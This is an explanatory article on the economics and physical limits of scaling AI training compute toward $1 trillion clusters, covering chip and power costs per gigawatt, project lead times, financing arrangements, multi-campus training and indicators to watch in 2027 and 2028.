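At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for 26 GW of IT power, or 32 to 37 GW with cooling. At other estimated prices, it buys less. Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt costs up to $50 billion. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts 156 GW of data center demand by 2030 for nearly $7 trillion, which works out to $45 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information.

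According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's chips for Anthropic, and $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers. Together, the chips and data centers also come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, so $1 trillion would buy about 22 GW.

The number of H100-equivalents that $1 trillion buys depends on when it is spent, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt while the cost per watt barely changes. At Abilene's price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, it buys 32 million. At the prices implied for Fairwater and Stargate New Mexico, it buys 52 million to 76 million. If chips kept improving by 25 percent a year after 2028, it would buy about 120 million in 2030. Aschenbrenner's price and chip count for 2030 could therefore both be right, with about a third of the power he expected.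 However, the estimates for unfinished sites assume particular chips, and the owners have not said what they will install.

### Why growth might slow

Larger projects take longer to start. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each level of spending on computing:

| Investment by one developer | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
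| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay the next round. At the 2025 growth rate, a developer would own $1 trillion of computing equipment by about 2030, but the added delays would move that to about 2035. The estimate covers all the equipment a developer uses, so a single trillion-dollar cluster would come later.

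Lead times can shrink. xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, and owners can apply for permits before they have funding. The researchers acknowledged that the true effect could be half as large as they estimated. There was also no slowdown in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. But the longest delays in the table come from new chip factories, and developers are only now reaching the scale that requires new factories.

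Money could also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* extrapolated the growth in the cost of training systems, starting from Abilene at $22–28 billion. It projected $140 billion in 2028, which it called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it predicted investors would refuse unless AI had become far more capable. If budgets stopped rising, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years. A commenter on the post objected that chipmakers would cut their prices once budgets stopped rising, but a reply calculated that this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Fairwater, the most expensive site due in 2028, is already well below the projected $140 billion.

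Leading developers may also become unable to grow faster than everyone else. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. For their capacity to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

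Finally, inference reduces the need for one enormous site, because a company can serve customers from many smaller sites wherever electricity is available. In 2025 AI companies used roughly equal amounts of power for training, experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI and EPRI. If most new revenue comes from inference, developers could keep adding capacity quickly without building a 10 GW cluster.

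### Why growth might continue

Developers that cannot find enough power in one place can link several sites. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI analyzed an extreme case, an 11,000 km fiber-optic ring joining data centers across the United States. Each update to the model would need two trips around the ring, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would still have time for about 240 million updates, more than the 2030 run requires. The connections would need far more bandwidth than one current switch provides, but Epoch AI considered extra fiber cheap compared with the chips.

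*Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter survey, describes a growing industry focus on training across several campuses and cites Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus. Epoch AI noted in June that developers had shown that training across campuses works, but not yet at the scale of the largest runs.

OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If it succeeds, it will have as much power as the cluster Aschenbrenner projected for 2028, a year early, but spread over many sites. Linking those sites could give OpenAI much of the benefit he expected, though it would not meet his projection of a single cluster.

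Lenders have been willing to finance more computing. Investors arranged much of Anthropic's nearly $50 billion of debt in early 2026, before its revenue jumped. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same financing arrangement for more than 20 GW of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028.

However, Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip financing. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest instead of the 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. The rate is higher partly because the guaranteed lenders are repaid first. Google gives similar support to the data centers. Lenders that rely on Broadcom or Google have not shown that they would finance a developer without that support, and a $1 trillion cluster would need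 about 20 times as much money.

### Signs to watch in 2027

The size record will probably change little in the first half of 2027, but that alone would not mean growth had slowed. Three sites due later are a better test. Epoch AI expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and QTS Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November. Hyperion should follow in January 2028. If all three are more than a few months late, the 2028 step will be in doubt.

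For a 10 GW site to open by the end of 2028, construction would have to be visible by 2027, since the large sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years to reach their first gigawatt. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a large expansion of power needs three to five years' notice, so planning for a 100 GW cluster in 2030 would have to begin between 2025 and 2027. The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year from 2000 to 2010. At that pace, powering a 100 GW cluster would take four years of new plants.

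Turbine orders would be an early sign of a plan to build a 100 GW cluster. The closest example so far is SoftBank's order of just under 8 GW for one Ohio site, and a 100 GW cluster would need more than ten times as much. GE Vernova's production is nearly fully booked into the next decade, so the buyer would have to take over other customers' places in the queue or use many smaller machines.

By October 2026, Nvidia had committed to $92 billion of purchases for the year to January 2029, which is a useful guide to chip supply. That figure should rise as Nvidia places more orders, and the size of the increase will show how much it expects to sell in 2028. New chip factories take four to five years to build, so any that will supply a 2030 cluster must already be under construction.

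A training run would be the most direct evidence. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if trends held, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No single site is likely to have that many before November 2027, so a developer starting such a run earlier would have to link sites.
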